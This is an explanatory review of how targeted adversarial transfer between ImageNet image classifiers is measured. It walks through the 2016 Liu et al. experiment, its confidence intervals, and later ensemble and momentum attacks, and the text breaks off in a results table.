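# Measuring targeted adversarial transferability: early ImageNet estimates and evaluation protocols

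## What is targeted transfer, and how is its rate computed?

Targeted transfer occurs when an attack made against one image classifier also causes a second classifier to output the class the attacker chose. For example, an attacker alters a photograph of a dog so that one classifier outputs "toaster", then gives the same image to a separately trained classifier. If the second classifier also outputs "toaster", the attack has transferred with its target. If it outputs some other wrong class, the attack has transferred only in a weaker, untargeted sense. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-Box Attacks*, found that untargeted transfer was common, but that images made against a single model almost never transferred with their target.

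Their classifiers, like most in this literature, were trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the relevant subset, which is used in an annual recognition contest. Since 2012 this subset has had 1,000 classes, 1,281,167 training images and 50,000 validation images (50 per class). Every image has one true label. No class contains another, but many are similar, and 120 are dog breeds. Given an image, a classifier assigns a probability to each of the 1,000 classes and predicts the one with the highest.

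An adversarial example is an image that an attacker has altered slightly to make a classifier mislabel it. The attacker uses the gradients of one classifier, the source model, to work out the alteration, then tries the image on another classifier, the victim model. Many papers call the victim the "target model", which is easy to confuse with the target class, the wrong class that the attacker wants the victim to predict. Researchers first reported transfer in 2013, when small images of handwritten digits made to fool one network also fooled networks with different settings or training data.

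Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*, distinguish white-box attacks, in which the attacker has the model's architecture and all its parameters, from black-box attacks, in which the attacker lacks them. A black-box attacker may still be able to send the model inputs and read its outputs, or may have no contact with it at all. In a transfer test, the attacker has white-box access to the source model and no contact with the victim until the image is finished.

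### The two rates

Take N adversarial images. For each one, write x′ for the altered image, y for its true class, t for its target class and v(x′) for the class that the victim model outputs. Then:

untargeted transfer rate = (number of images with v(x′) ≠ y) / N

targeted transfer rate = (number of images with v(x′) = t) / N

*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives both rates in essentially this form. Liu and colleagues had measured the same things ten years earlier under other names. Their "matching rate" is the targeted transfer rate. Their "accuracy" is the share of adversarial images that the victim still classifies correctly, so the untargeted rate is 100% minus that accuracy.

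The target class t is always different from the true class y, so whenever the victim outputs t, the image counts as both a targeted and an untargeted success. The targeted rate can therefore equal the untargeted rate but never exceed it.

An invented example with ten images shows the arithmetic.

| Image | True class | Target class | Victim's output | Wrong? | On target? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
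| 1 | Siberian husky | toaster | malamute | yes | no |
| 2 | school bus | sea lion | minibus | yes | no |
| 3 | banana | castle | banana | no | no |
| 4 | pug | airliner | French bulldog | yes | no |
| 5 | teapot | zebra | coffeepot | yes | no |
| 6 | castle | strawberry | palace | yes | no |
| 7 | airliner | violin | warplane | yes | no |
| 8 | goldfish | umbrella | umbrella | yes | yes |
| 9 | grand piano | tractor | grand piano | no | no |
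| 10 | lemon | volcano | orange | yes | no |

The victim misclassifies eight of the ten images, so the untargeted transfer rate is 80%. It outputs the attacker's chosen class for one image, so the targeted transfer rate is 10%. Dividing by the eight errors instead of the ten images would give a targeted rate of 12.5%, so comparing two papers requires checking which denominator each one uses.

The targeted rate is guaranteed not to exceed the untargeted rate only when both are measured on the same images, and often they are not. Liu and colleagues, for instance, made one set of images with an untargeted attack and another with a targeted attack, and their main comparison takes one rate from each set. A gap between two such rates may arise because the victim model misclassifies the targeted images as classes other than the target, or because those images cause fewer errors than the untargeted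 ones.

The untargeted rate also counts a classifier's mistakes on unaltered photographs as successes for the attacker, a problem the targeted rate largely avoids. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, tested an ordinary Inception v3 network, a standard ImageNet classifier of the time, that classified 78.4% of clean validation images correctly. An attack that changed nothing would score an untargeted rate of 21.6% against it. Liu and colleagues avoided the problem by using only images that all their models classified correctly before the attack, and Wang, Zheng and colleagues do the same.

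General damage to an image can similarly inflate the untargeted rate. Wang, Zheng and colleagues point out that a large enough change may remove some of what a classifier needs to recognise the object, which lowers accuracy in many models whether or not they share any particular weakness. Such damage is much less likely to push a victim model towards one named class out of a thousand, so a high targeted rate is better evidence that two models respond alike to the same alteration.

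### How the attack builds an image

The standard attack of the period is the basic iterative method, which Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, introduced. It works on the cross-entropy loss, J, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a stated class, and so is close to zero when that probability is close to 1 and grows as the probability falls. The untargeted form raises the loss on the true class:

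1. Start from the clean image x.
2. Run the image through the source model and compute the gradient of J for the true class y. For each pixel value, the sign of the gradient shows whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss.
3. Move every pixel value by a small fixed step, α, in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Clip the result. Any value that has moved further than ε from the original goes back to that limit, and any value outside the range 0 to 255 goes back inside it.
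5. Repeat from step 2 for a set number of rounds.

In symbols, with k counting the rounds:

x′(k+1) = Clip[ x′(k) + α · sign(∇J(x′(k), y)) ]

The targeted form lowers the loss on the target class instead:

x′(k+1) = Clip[ x′(k) − α · sign(∇J(x′(k), t)) ]

The targeted update is the same except that the target class t replaces y and a minus sign replaces the plus, so each step makes the target more probable. The untargeted attack only pushes the image away from one class, without specifying which class it should end up in.

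Kurakin and colleagues set α to 1, on the scale where pixel values run from 0 to 255, and ran the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε rounds. For ε = 16, both expressions give 20, which is four more than the 16 steps in one direction that would take a pixel value to its limit. A pixel value that starts at 100 can finish anywhere from 84 to 116, but one that starts at 250 can rise only to 255, the top of the scale.

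They added the targeted form because the untargeted one produced uninteresting mistakes on ImageNet, such as mistaking one breed of sled dog for another. They chose as the target the least-likely class, the one to which the model gives the lowest probability for the clean image, which is usually very unlike the true class. The same procedure works with any other target, and according to the 2018 competition report by Kurakin and colleagues, it almost always reaches the target on the source model if it runs for enough rounds. However, neither update formula includes the victim model v, so nothing in the procedure favours changes that would also work on v.

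### Measuring the size of the change

The perturbation limit ε is the largest change the attacker may make to any single pixel value. Recent papers often rescale pixel values to between 0 and 1 and write the limit as a fraction, so 16/255 is the same limit as ε = 16. Kurakin and colleagues kept most of their experiments to ε ≤ 16, on the grounds that people see such changes as slight noise, if they notice them at all.

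Liu and colleagues measured size differently, by root mean square deviation (RMSD). For an image with M pixel values, where x_i is the original value and x′_i the altered one:

RMSD = √( Σ (x′_i − x_i)² / M )

The RMSD measures the typical change to a pixel value, while ε limits the largest change. If an attacker moves every pixel value by 16, the RMSD is 16. If the attacker moves only a quarter of them by 16, the RMSD falls to 8, though the largest change is still 16. The RMSD can never exceed the largest change, which allows a rough comparison between papers that use different measures. The single-model attacks in the 2016 study produced images with an average RMSD of about 23. An image with that RMSD must have at least one change of 23 or more, which would exceed a limit of ε = 16. Unusually small alterations therefore don't explain the low targeted rates in that study.

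### The chance level

Some adversarial images will hit the target by chance. If the attacker picks each target at random from the 999 wrong classes, and the victim's errors are independent of that choice, each error matches the target with probability 1/999. The expected targeted rate is then the untargeted rate divided by 999, which is at most about 0.1%.

At this rate, about one image in 1,000 would hit its target by chance. With 100 images, the expected number of chance hits is 0.1, and the probability of at least one is a little under 10%. A targeted rate of 1% on 100 images is therefore ten times the chance level but still very weak evidence, because it rests on a single image. On a data set with ten classes, such as the handwritten digits used in 2013, the chance level is about 11%, so a targeted rate of a few per cent would not be evidence of targeted transfer.

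The 0.1% figure assumes random targets. Classifiers tend to confuse similar things, so they probably output a target class by chance less often than this when its meaning is far from the true class, and more often when it is close. Liu and colleagues, who chose distant targets by hand, added random (Gaussian) noise to their 100 images, and none of their five models output the target class for any of them. The test is too small to distinguish 0.1% from zero, but it does show that noise doesn't easily produce the target class.

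### What a researcher has to decide first

Computing a rate with either formula requires choosing the images, target classes, models, perturbation size, attack settings and success criterion. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, reviewed more than a hundred transfer attacks and found no standard framework for evaluating them. When they ran the attacks under the same settings, some failed to beat older baselines.

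The images may be a hundred hand-checked photographs or a whole validation set, with or without images the victim already misclassifies. Researchers have used the least-likely class, a random class, or one picked by hand as remote in meaning as the target. An architecture's name may not be enough to identify a model, because one architecture can come with several sets of trained parameters. According to the 2026 review, newer downloadable versions of the ResNet family, a common choice of source and victim, had stronger training and resist attacks better than the old ones.

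Perturbation size affects the two rates differently. Wang, Zheng and colleagues prefer ε = 4 for untargeted tests, so that crude damage to the image doesn't affect the result. They use ε = 16 for targeted tests because most attacks have a targeted rate of nearly zero at ε = 4, which makes them impossible to compare. Among attack settings, the number of rounds matters most. Wang, Ge and colleagues give untargeted attacks 10 rounds and targeted attacks 300, fifteen times the 20 rounds that the 2016 rule allows at ε = 16.

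The criterion for success has the most hidden variation, partly because many papers call both transfer rates the "attack success rate". The target class may have to be the victim's first prediction (top-1) or only one of its first five (top-5). The count may include every image the attack produced, or only those that already succeeded on the source model (prefiltering). Wang, Zheng and colleagues sometimes also divide the transfer rate by the same attack's success rate with full access to the victim, so that a victim that is hard to fool by any method is not mistaken for a case of poor transfer. The file format can also matter, because attack programs compute with fractional pixel values that ordinary image files cannot hold. Wang, Ge and colleagues advise saving each adversarial image as a PNG or JPG before testing it on the victim.

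## What did the first ImageNet experiment find in 2016?

Before 2016, researchers had tested transfer mostly on small data sets of handwritten digits, traffic signs and tiny colour photographs. Liu and colleagues tested it on ImageNet and were the first to measure how often a victim model there output the attacker's chosen class, called the target class. When they used a single source model, about 80% of their untargeted images fooled the victim, but fewer than 2% of their targeted images produced the target class. When they optimised each image against four models together, a fifth model output the target class for 11 to 46% of the images. Liu and colleagues presented the work at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2017.

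### Models, images and attack

The researchers downloaded five trained classifiers. Three were ResNet-50, ResNet-101 and ResNet-152, which share a design but differ in their number of layers. The other two, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet, each have a different design. On the clean validation images, top-1 accuracy ranged from 68.3% for VGG-16 to 74.6% for ResNet-152.

The researchers drew 100 images at random from the validation images that all five models classified correctly. For each image, they hand-picked a target class far in meaning from the true class, such as a window screen for a viaduct, a hamster for broccoli, and a kite for a French bulldog. Each model served in turn as the source, with the other four as victims, giving 20 source-victim pairs. With 100 images per pair, each image accounts for one percentage point of a pair's result.

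Their main attack had no fixed limit ε. It added a penalty for the size of the change to the loss. Write p_c(x′) for the probability that the source model gives to class c, and d(x, x′) for the RMSD between the clean and the altered image:

untargeted: minimise λ · d(x, x′) − log(1 − p_y(x′))

targeted: minimise λ · d(x, x′) − log p_t(x′)

The logarithm approaches zero as the probability of the true class y falls to zero in the untargeted form, and as the probability of the target class t rises to one in the targeted form. The constant λ sets the weight given to the size of the change. They minimised both forms with Adam, a standard optimiser that scales the step for each pixel value by the recent history of its gradients, for 100 rounds, by which point the loss had converged.

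The results depended heavily on the learning rate, which sets the step size. With a small learning rate, Adam found images that fooled the source model at an RMSD below 2, whatever the value of λ, but those images rarely transferred. In a run with average RMSDs of 1.2 to 1.6, the victim models still classified 84 to 100% of the untargeted images correctly, with a mean of 92%. Liu and colleagues therefore raised the learning rate to 4, which gave an RMSD of about 23. Their high untargeted transfer rate comes from changes about 18 times as large as those that had already fooled the source model.

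### Results with one source model

In each cell below, the first number is the percentage of untargeted images that the victim still classified correctly, and the second is the percentage of targeted images that it classified as the target class.

| Source model | ResNet-152 | ResNet-101 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | GoogLeNet | Row sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | – | 13 / 2 | 18 / 1 | 19 / 1 | 11 / 1 | 61 / 5 |
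| ResNet-101 | 19 / 3 | – | 21 / 3 | 21 / 2 | 12 / 1 | 73 / 9 |
| ResNet-50 | 23 / 4 | 20 / 2 | – | 21 / 1 | 18 / 1 | 82 / 8 |
| VGG-16 | 22 / 2 | 17 / 1 | 17 / 2 | – | 5 / 1 | 61 / 6 |
| GoogLeNet | 39 / 1 | 38 / 1 | 34 / 0 | 19 / 1 | – | 130 / 3 |

Across the 20 pairs of source and victim models, the victims' mean accuracy on the untargeted images was 20.35%, so they misclassified 79.65% of them. The mean targeted transfer rate was only 1.55%, and the top-5 rate was at most 11% for any pair. The attack did succeed on the source model, where every untargeted image caused an error and every targeted image produced its target class.

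A rate of 1.55% is very low but above chance. The 2,000 tests produced 31 hits, compared with about 1.6 (1,593 errors divided by 999 wrong classes) expected if the victims had misclassified the targeted images as often as the untargeted ones and their wrong predictions had been random. The six pairs in which both models are ResNets account for 15 of the hits, a mean rate of 2.5%, against 1.1% for the other 14 pairs. GoogLeNet was the weakest source on both measures.

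Many of the targeted images probably fooled other models without producing the class the attacker wanted. The tables do not show how often this happened with the five models. The nearest figure is for Clarifai, a commercial image classifier, which gave labels unrelated to the true class for 57% of the targeted images made on VGG-16.

### How precise are rates from 100 images?

If a pair of models has a true targeted transfer rate p and the 100 images are independent draws, the number of hits follows a binomial distribution. The exact (Clopper–Pearson) 95% interval contains every p for which the probability of a count at least as high as the observed one and the probability of a count at least as low are both above 2.5%.

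With zero hits, the upper end follows from the probability of no hits in 100 images, which is (1 − p)^100. Setting this to 0.025 gives p = 1 − 0.025^(1/100), or 3.6%. The other cases need the full binomial formula.

| Hits in 100 images | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0 to 3.6% |
| 1 | 1% | 0.03 to 5.4% |
| 4 | 4% | 1.1 to 9.9% |

A true rate of 1.5% lies inside all three intervals, so the 20 pairs could all have the same rate, and the table does not justify ranking them. ResNet-50 images hit the target on ResNet-152 four times and GoogLeNet images never hit it on ResNet-50, but this difference could be due to chance. If two pairs have equal true rates, and four images each hit the target for only one of the pairs, all four hits will belong to the same pair one time in eight.

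Pooling the pairs reduces the uncertainty less than the total of 2,000 tests suggests, because the tests may not be independent. Every image appears in 20 tests, always with the same target class, and some image-target combinations may be easier than others. If the tests were independent, 31 hits would give an interval of about 1.1 to 2.2%. The hits came from at least four different images, because one cell contains four hits, but the number need not be much higher. A very cautious reader could treat the whole table as a single test of 100 images with two hits, which puts the upper limit at 7%. That is still far below the 80% for untargeted transfer, so sampling error cannot explain the gap.

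These intervals account only for the random sampling of images, not for the choice of the five models or for a few people having picked the target classes by hand.

### Larger changes, random noise and one-step attacks

Making the changes to the images a third larger made no difference to how often the target transferred. Liu and colleagues raised the learning rate again to test whether the changes were still too small, and obtained images with an RMSD of about 31. On the source models, 97 to 99% of these images produced the target class. On the victims the rate was between 0 and 5%, with 30 hits in 2,000 tests (1.5%) overall.

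They also compared the attack with Gaussian noise, drawing 100 random patterns for each image at every noise level. At an RMSD of 23.6, close to that of the main attack, the five models still classified between 67% and 86% of the noisy images correctly, with a mean of 77%. Noise of this size causes errors in about 23% of images that the models would otherwise get right, so 23% is a more useful baseline than zero for the 80% figure.

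The third check used attacks that compute the gradient only once and then take a single large step. The fast gradient method moves the image a distance B along the gradient, and the fast gradient sign method moves every pixel value by B in the direction given by the gradient's sign. In their targeted forms:

fast gradient: x′ = clip( x − B · ∇J(x, t) / ‖∇J(x, t)‖ )

fast gradient sign: x′ = clip( x − B · sign(∇J(x, t)) )

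Here J is the cross-entropy loss, as before, and clip keeps pixel values between 0 and 255. For untargeted attacks at an RMSD of about 23.5, a single fast gradient step worked slightly better than 100 rounds of Adam. The victims classified only 17.6% of the fast gradient images correctly on average. The sign version was weaker, and the victims classified a little over a quarter of its images correctly.

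The targeted one-step attack almost never worked, even on the model used to make the images. Its fast gradient images produced the target class in 1% of cases on that source model and in 0 to 2% of cases on the victims. The images made with Adam also had a near-zero success rate on the victims, but they had reached the target class on the source model every time, so only the Adam result is evidence about transfer.

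### Attacking four models at once

Liu and colleagues reasoned that an image which fools several models is more likely to fool one more. They therefore optimised each image against an ensemble of four of their models and kept the fifth as the victim. The targeted objective becomes:

minimise λ · d(x, x′) − log( α₁p₁(x′) + α₂p₂(x′) + α₃p₃(x′) + α₄p₄(x′) )

where p₁ to p₄ are the probabilities that the four source models give to the target class, and the weights α add up to 1. They set all four weights to a quarter. In each round they computed a separate Adam update for each model, with a learning rate of 8, and added all four to the image. They again ran 100 rounds.

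The objective rewards a high average probability, which is less demanding than a high probability on every model. If three models give the target class a probability of 0.98 and the fourth gives it 0.02, the average is 0.74 and the loss is 0.30. If all four give it 0.98, the loss is 0.02. Raising the probability on the fourth model still lowers the loss, but most of the possible reduction comes from the first three. This fits the results on the source models, which output the target class for 63 to 99% of the images, compared with 100% for a single-source attack.

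| Victim left out of the ensemble | RMSD | Target class on the four source models | Target class on the victim | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 30.68 | 70 to 97% | 38% | 28 to 48% |
| ResNet-101 | 30.76 | 69 to 98% | 43% | 33 to 53% |
| ResNet-50 | 30.26 | 77 to 99% | 46% | 36 to 56% |
| VGG-16 | 31.13 | 63 to 78% | 24% | 16 to 34% |
| GoogLeNet | 29.70 | 83 to 99% | 11% | 6 to 19% |

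The mean across the victims is 32.4%, about twenty times the single-source figure. The ensemble images had larger pixel changes than the main single-source images, but this is unlikely to explain any of the improvement, because the single-source run with equally large changes (an RMSD of 31) reached only 1.5%.

Some of the five victims were more similar to their source models than others. When the victim was a ResNet, two of the four source models were also ResNets, and the rate was 38 to 46%. For VGG-16 and GoogLeNet, the ensemble contained no model from the same family, and the rates were 24% and 11%. The interval for GoogLeNet does not overlap with that of any ResNet. The two lower rates are therefore better estimates of how well the method works on an unfamiliar architecture. They are still well above the single-source results. At the same RMSD, no single source model had achieved more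 than one hit in 100 on GoogLeNet.

Using ensembles also improved untargeted attacks. Ensemble images with an RMSD of about 17 reduced the victim model's accuracy to between 0 and 6%, depending on which model was left out of the ensemble. Ensembles did not help one-step targeted attacks, which at an RMSD of 30 to 31 produced the target class in at most 1% of cases on any model, including the source models.

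### Comparing RMSD with ε

Later studies mostly limit the largest change to any pixel value, so comparing their results with the 2016 rates requires relating that limit to RMSD. If no value may change by more than ε, the mean squared change is at most ε², so the RMSD is at most ε. With ε = 16, an image reaches an RMSD of 16 only if every pixel value changes by the full 16. The 2016 targeted ensemble images had an average RMSD of about 30, nearly twice that maximum, and the untargeted ensemble images averaged about 17, also above it.

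The limit of 16 became common but not universal. *On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations* (2021) describes both 16 and 32 as standard practice, while the benchmark in *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (2023) used a limit of 8, which caps the RMSD at 8.

In practice the difference is larger than the limit suggests, because most attacks stay well below it. Chen, Tao and colleagues (2021) measured the RMSD of several attacks limited to ε = 16 in *Measuring the Transferability of ℓ∞ Attacks by the ℓ2 Norm*. Projected gradient descent, a close relative of the basic iterative method, generally reached about 7, because the gradient is large for a few pixels and small for most, so many pixels change little. Two attacks that add momentum, which carries part of the earlier steps into each new one, mostly reached about 12. Pixel values in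 the 2016 ensemble images therefore typically changed more than four times as much as they do with ordinary projected gradient descent under the later limit.

Chen and colleagues also showed that this difference affects transfer. They ran seven attacks on four source models and tested the resulting images on nine victim models. When they stopped each attack at an RMSD of 15, the untargeted transfer rates became nearly the same for almost all the attacks. Some attacks had seemed to transfer better partly because they changed the image more.

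They measured only untargeted transfer. Perturbation size seems to matter less for targeted transfer from a single source, since increasing it from 23 to 31 did not help. The fact that the images exceeded the later limit therefore probably matters little for the near-zero single-source rate, which a tighter limit would hardly have raised. It matters more for the ensemble rates. Liu and colleagues did not report targeted ensemble attacks at an RMSD below 16, so their 11 to 46% cannot serve as an estimate for ε = 16, where the true rate is probably lower.

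### The geometric explanation

To explain these results, Liu and colleagues first compared the gradients of their models. For each image, they computed the cosine of the angle between two models' gradients, which is 1 if the gradients point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The averages for the ten pairs of models were between 0.01 and 0.04, so the gradients were almost at right angles.

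For a very small step along the source model's gradient, the cosine has a direct meaning. The victim's loss changes by roughly

step length × ‖∇J_v‖ × cos θ

where ∇J_v is the victim's own gradient and θ is the angle between the two. With a cosine of 0.02, the step has a fiftieth of the effect that an equally long step along the victim's own gradient would have. This fits the run with tiny changes, in which few images transferred. It does not fit the fast gradient attack, which follows the source gradient in a straight line and still made the victims misclassify more than 80% of the images. At that distance the gradient at the clean image is evidently a poor guide to what the victim will do.

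The gradients are also more closely related than "near-orthogonal" suggests. *Adapting Auxiliary Losses Using Gradient Similarity* (2018) illustrates how quickly the cosine between two random vectors approaches zero as the number of dimensions grows. An image of 224 × 224 pixels in three colours has 150,528 values, and the cosine between random vectors with that many dimensions typically has a magnitude of about 0.0026. The measured averages are all positive and 4 to 15 times as large.

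Some of the disagreement between gradients may be noise. In *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2018) averaged the source model's gradient over many copies of an image with random noise added. The averaged gradient had a higher cosine similarity with the victim's gradient than the ordinary one did, and the similarity rose as they averaged over more copies. They explain this by saying that the gradient at a single point combines a direction that several models share with small-scale fluctuations specific to one model. *Reducing Adversarial Example Transferability Using Gradient Regularization* (2019) later treated the cosine as a significant cause of transfer in its own right, and *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023) linked transfer to a trade-off between gradient similarity and the smoothness of the source model.

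The second part of the explanation concerns decision boundaries, where a model's prediction changes from one class to another. Liu and colleagues varied a photograph of an anemone fish in two directions, one along the gradient of VGG-16 and the other random and at right angles to it. They plotted the class that each model predicted at every point of the resulting plane. All five models gave the correct class in a limited region around the original image, and the edges of the five regions lay close together. A change that moves the image out of this region for one model will therefore often do so for the others, which is enough for untargeted transfer.

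*The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) quantified this idea, though with handwritten digits and malware data instead of ImageNet. For two neural networks trained on digits, the boundary lay an average of 1.64 from the clean image in the direction of an attack, while the two networks' boundaries were only 0.32 apart. An attack that goes slightly past the source model's boundary will usually cross the victim's boundary too.

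Wu and colleagues pointed out that similar decision boundaries cannot fully explain even untargeted transfer, because similarity is symmetric and transfer isn't. In their ImageNet tests, 58.7% of the images made on DenseNet-121 with an iterated attack fooled a VGG-13 network, but only 15.9% of those made on the VGG-13 network fooled DenseNet-121. The 2016 table shows a similar asymmetry. ResNet-152 correctly classified 39% of the images made on GoogLeNet, while GoogLeNet correctly classified only 11% of those made on ResNet-152.

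For targeted attacks, the most informative detail of the plot is how few classes it contains. ResNet-50 output nine different classes anywhere in the plane, VGG-16 and ResNet-152 ten each, and ResNet-101 and GoogLeNet 21 each. So for any given model, at least 979 of the 1,000 classes did not occur in the plane at all. Liu and colleagues suggest that this partly explains why one-step targeted attacks fail even on the source model, since such an attack can only move along a line. The argument is suggestive, but the plane follows a gradient that leads away from the true class. A targeted one-step attack follows the gradient towards its target, and may meet different classes along the way.

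The count does not explain why the targets that Adam reached failed to transfer to the victim. Adam recomputes the gradient in every round, so its search isn't confined to a line or a plane, and it found the target class on the source model for all 100 images. Nor can the gradient cosines explain why errors transfer but targets do not, because Liu and colleagues report only one set, with no separate figures for gradients towards a target class.

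Liu and colleagues came closer to an answer in their last plot, which used the same photograph and a targeted image made against every model except ResNet-101. It marked the region in which each model output the target class. These regions largely coincided for the four source models, while ResNet-101's had nearly the same centre but was much smaller. An attack on one model can stop anywhere in that model's target region, including parts where other models output something else. An attack on four models has to find a point that lies in most of their regions at once, which is more likely to be near the common centre, where a fifth model may also output the target class. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (2025) similarly notes that a direction that leads to the target class in one model may miss it in another, because the boundaries differ in shape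 and extent. In 2016, however, the ImageNet evidence for this explanation was a single plane through a single photograph, with one model left out. Liu and colleagues did not measure how often target regions overlap across their 100 images.

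## Did other ImageNet experiments up to 2018 agree?

Three studies from 2017 and 2018 agree with the 2016 experiment that targeted transfer is much rarer than untargeted transfer, but none repeats the measurement that gave 1.55%. Only one reports targeted transfer from a single source model, and it counts success more loosely and allows larger changes to the image. The other two attacked ensembles, with targeted rates ranging from almost zero to 72%.

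### Eighteen models, one source at a time

*Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) compared 18 ImageNet classifiers from seven families, including VGG, Inception, ResNet and DenseNet. Each model served as the source of adversarial images for the other 17, giving 306 ordered pairs, compared with 20 in 2016. The researchers drew 1,000 validation images at random and excluded those that the source model misclassified. They ran three attacks on each remaining image: one untargeted, one targeting a random class and one targeting the least-likely class. The least-likely class was nearly always far in meaning from the true class. On Inception-v1 (also called GoogLeNet), 96.6% of the least-likely classes were more than five steps from the true class in WordNet, the hierarchy of word meanings that organises ImageNet.

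Two of their four attacks were the fast gradient sign method and its iterated form. The other two, C&W (named after Carlini and Wagner) and EAD, look for the smallest change that reaches the target. C&W works as follows:

minimise ‖x′ − x‖² + λ · max( max over i ≠ t of z_i(x′) − z_t(x′), −κ )

Here z_i is the logit of class i, the raw score that the model computes before converting scores into probabilities. The constant κ is the lead the target class must have over the runner-up. With κ = 0, the search doesn't push the image any further once it has crossed the source model's boundary. A larger κ pushes the image deeper into the target region. EAD adds a penalty on the sum of the absolute changes.

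Su and colleagues allowed large pixel changes in their transfer tests, setting ε to 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 for the iterated attack. Their released code, *Adversarial Survey* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2018), keeps pixel values between −0.5 and 0.5, so these limits correspond to about 26, 51 and 77 on the 0 to 255 scale. The largest is nearly five times the common limit of 16.

Untargeted attacks generally transferred significantly better than targeted ones. At the largest ε, the iterated untargeted attack transferred almost 100% of the time between models of the same family (DenseNet, ResNet or VGG), but often did much worse between families. Even on the source model, one-step targeted attacks succeeded on fewer than 3% of images at every setting. Su and colleagues report transfer rates for each pair of models in heatmaps but give no average for targeted transfer to compare with the 1.55%.

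An average would in any case measure something different from Liu's targeted rates. *Adversarial Survey* counted a targeted success whenever the target class was among the victim's first five predictions, which raises the chance level for random targets from 0.1% to about 0.5%. It also counted every image the attack produced, including those that had failed on the source model. It may have used other targets besides the least-likely and random ones, since its example commands also attack the second most likely class, which a victim may well rank among its first five before any attack. If the published heatmaps pooled all three kinds of target, the targeted rates are too high for a comparison with Liu's hand-picked, distant classes.

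The untargeted rates also have problems. The 18 models take images of different sizes, and resizing an adversarial image weakens it, so Su and colleagues cropped the centre of the image when the victim took a smaller input and added a white border when it took a larger one. Cropping from 299 to 224 pixels a side discards 44% of the image, which could cause errors by itself.

They also kept images that the victim misclassifies without an attack. The smallest MobileNet misclassifies 58.5% of clean validation images, and VGG-16 misclassifies 28.5%. Even if every VGG-16 error were also a MobileNet error, MobileNet would still misclassify at least (58.5 − 28.5) / 71.5 = 42% of the images that VGG-16 gets right. An attack from VGG-16 that left those images unchanged would therefore have an untargeted success rate of at least 42% against MobileNet.

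### Were VGG networks better sources?

Su and colleagues found that adversarial images made on VGG-16 and VGG-19 transferred significantly better than those made on any other model, for both targeted and untargeted attacks. They suggest this is because later networks were developed from VGG's plain design.

The other studies do not support this as a general rule. In the 2016 experiment, VGG-16 images hit the target six times in 400 tests, compared with three to nine times for images from the other sources. Wu and colleagues found that VGG networks were the worst sources for untargeted attacks on other families. With an iterated attack at ε = 15, their VGG images fooled ResNets and DenseNets 11 to 27% of the time, compared with 36 to 64% for ResNet and DenseNet images tested on models outside their own family.

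Several differences could explain the disagreement. Wu's team used VGG networks with batch normalisation, a later addition that rescales the signals inside a network during training. They also set a lower perturbation limit and did not test the same ResNets. Neither study separates these possible causes, so the advantage of VGG sources may be specific to the models and settings that Su's team used.

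### Momentum attacks on six models at once

Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, presented at a computer vision conference in 2018, added momentum to the basic iterative method. In its targeted form, the attack repeats two updates:

g(k+1) = μ · g(k) + ∇J(x′(k), t) / ‖∇J(x′(k), t)‖₁

x′(k+1) = x′(k) − α · sign( g(k+1) )

The first line divides the new gradient by the sum of its absolute values, so that gradients from different rounds have the same scale, and adds the result to the running total g. The decay factor μ sets how much of the old total is kept. The researchers used μ = 1, which keeps all of it.

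Adding momentum raised the mean untargeted transfer rate from a single source to 52%, up from 24%, across the 12 pairs of ordinary models. The experiment used 1,000 validation images that all seven of its models classified correctly, with ε = 16 and ten rounds. Both rates are well below the 80% from 2016, when the changes to the images were larger.

Dong and colleagues report no targeted attacks from a single source model. They write that fooling another ImageNet model this way is "impossible", but they are citing Liu and colleagues' 2016 result, not reporting a new measurement. "Impossible" overstates that result, because 31 of the 2,000 tests hit the target.

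For targeted attacks, they started with ensembles, holding out one of the seven models as the victim and attacking the other six together. They averaged the models' logits, whereas Liu's team had averaged probabilities. Four of the seven models were ordinary classifiers, and the other three were trained with ensemble adversarial training, which adds adversarial images made on other models to the training data.

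Even with ε = 48, three times the usual limit, the ordinary victim models classified only 3 to 9% of the images as the target class when the attack didn't use momentum, and 11 to 18% when it did. On the adversarially trained victims, the momentum attack succeeded for 0.2 to 0.9% of the images. The six source models classified almost all the images as the target class.

A second set of experiments used the same ensembles, victims, number of rounds and momentum for both kinds of attack, which makes the comparison unusually clean. It limited the RMSD instead of the largest change, to 16 for untargeted attacks and 48 for targeted ones. Even with three times the limit, targeted attacks succeeded far less often. On the ordinary victims, their success rate was 17 to 22%, compared with 81 to 90% for untargeted attacks. On the adversarially trained victims, the targeted rate was 1.6 to 2.0% and the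 untargeted rate 56 to 67%.

### Larger ensembles and smoother gradients

Wu and colleagues also tested targeted attacks only on ensembles. For each experiment, they drew 5,000 validation images that all the models involved classified correctly. They do not say how they chose the target classes. With ε = 20, they compared an ordinary iterated attack with their variance-reduced attack, which averages each gradient over 20 noisy copies of the image.

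They considered the top-1 rates too small to show the improvement clearly, so their main results use the top-5 criterion, which makes the ordinary attack's rates 1.5 to 3 times as high. Their appendix gives the top-1 rates, which are the right ones to compare with the 2016 results. Each column below is a source ensemble and each row is a victim. Each cell gives the percentage for the ordinary attack, then the percentage for the variance-reduced one.

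| Victim | ResNet-101, DenseNet-121 | ResNet-18, -34 and -101, DenseNet-121 | VGG-11 and -13, ResNet-18 and -34, DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 11.6 / 37.1 | 30.3 / 55.2 | 10.1 / 35.1 |
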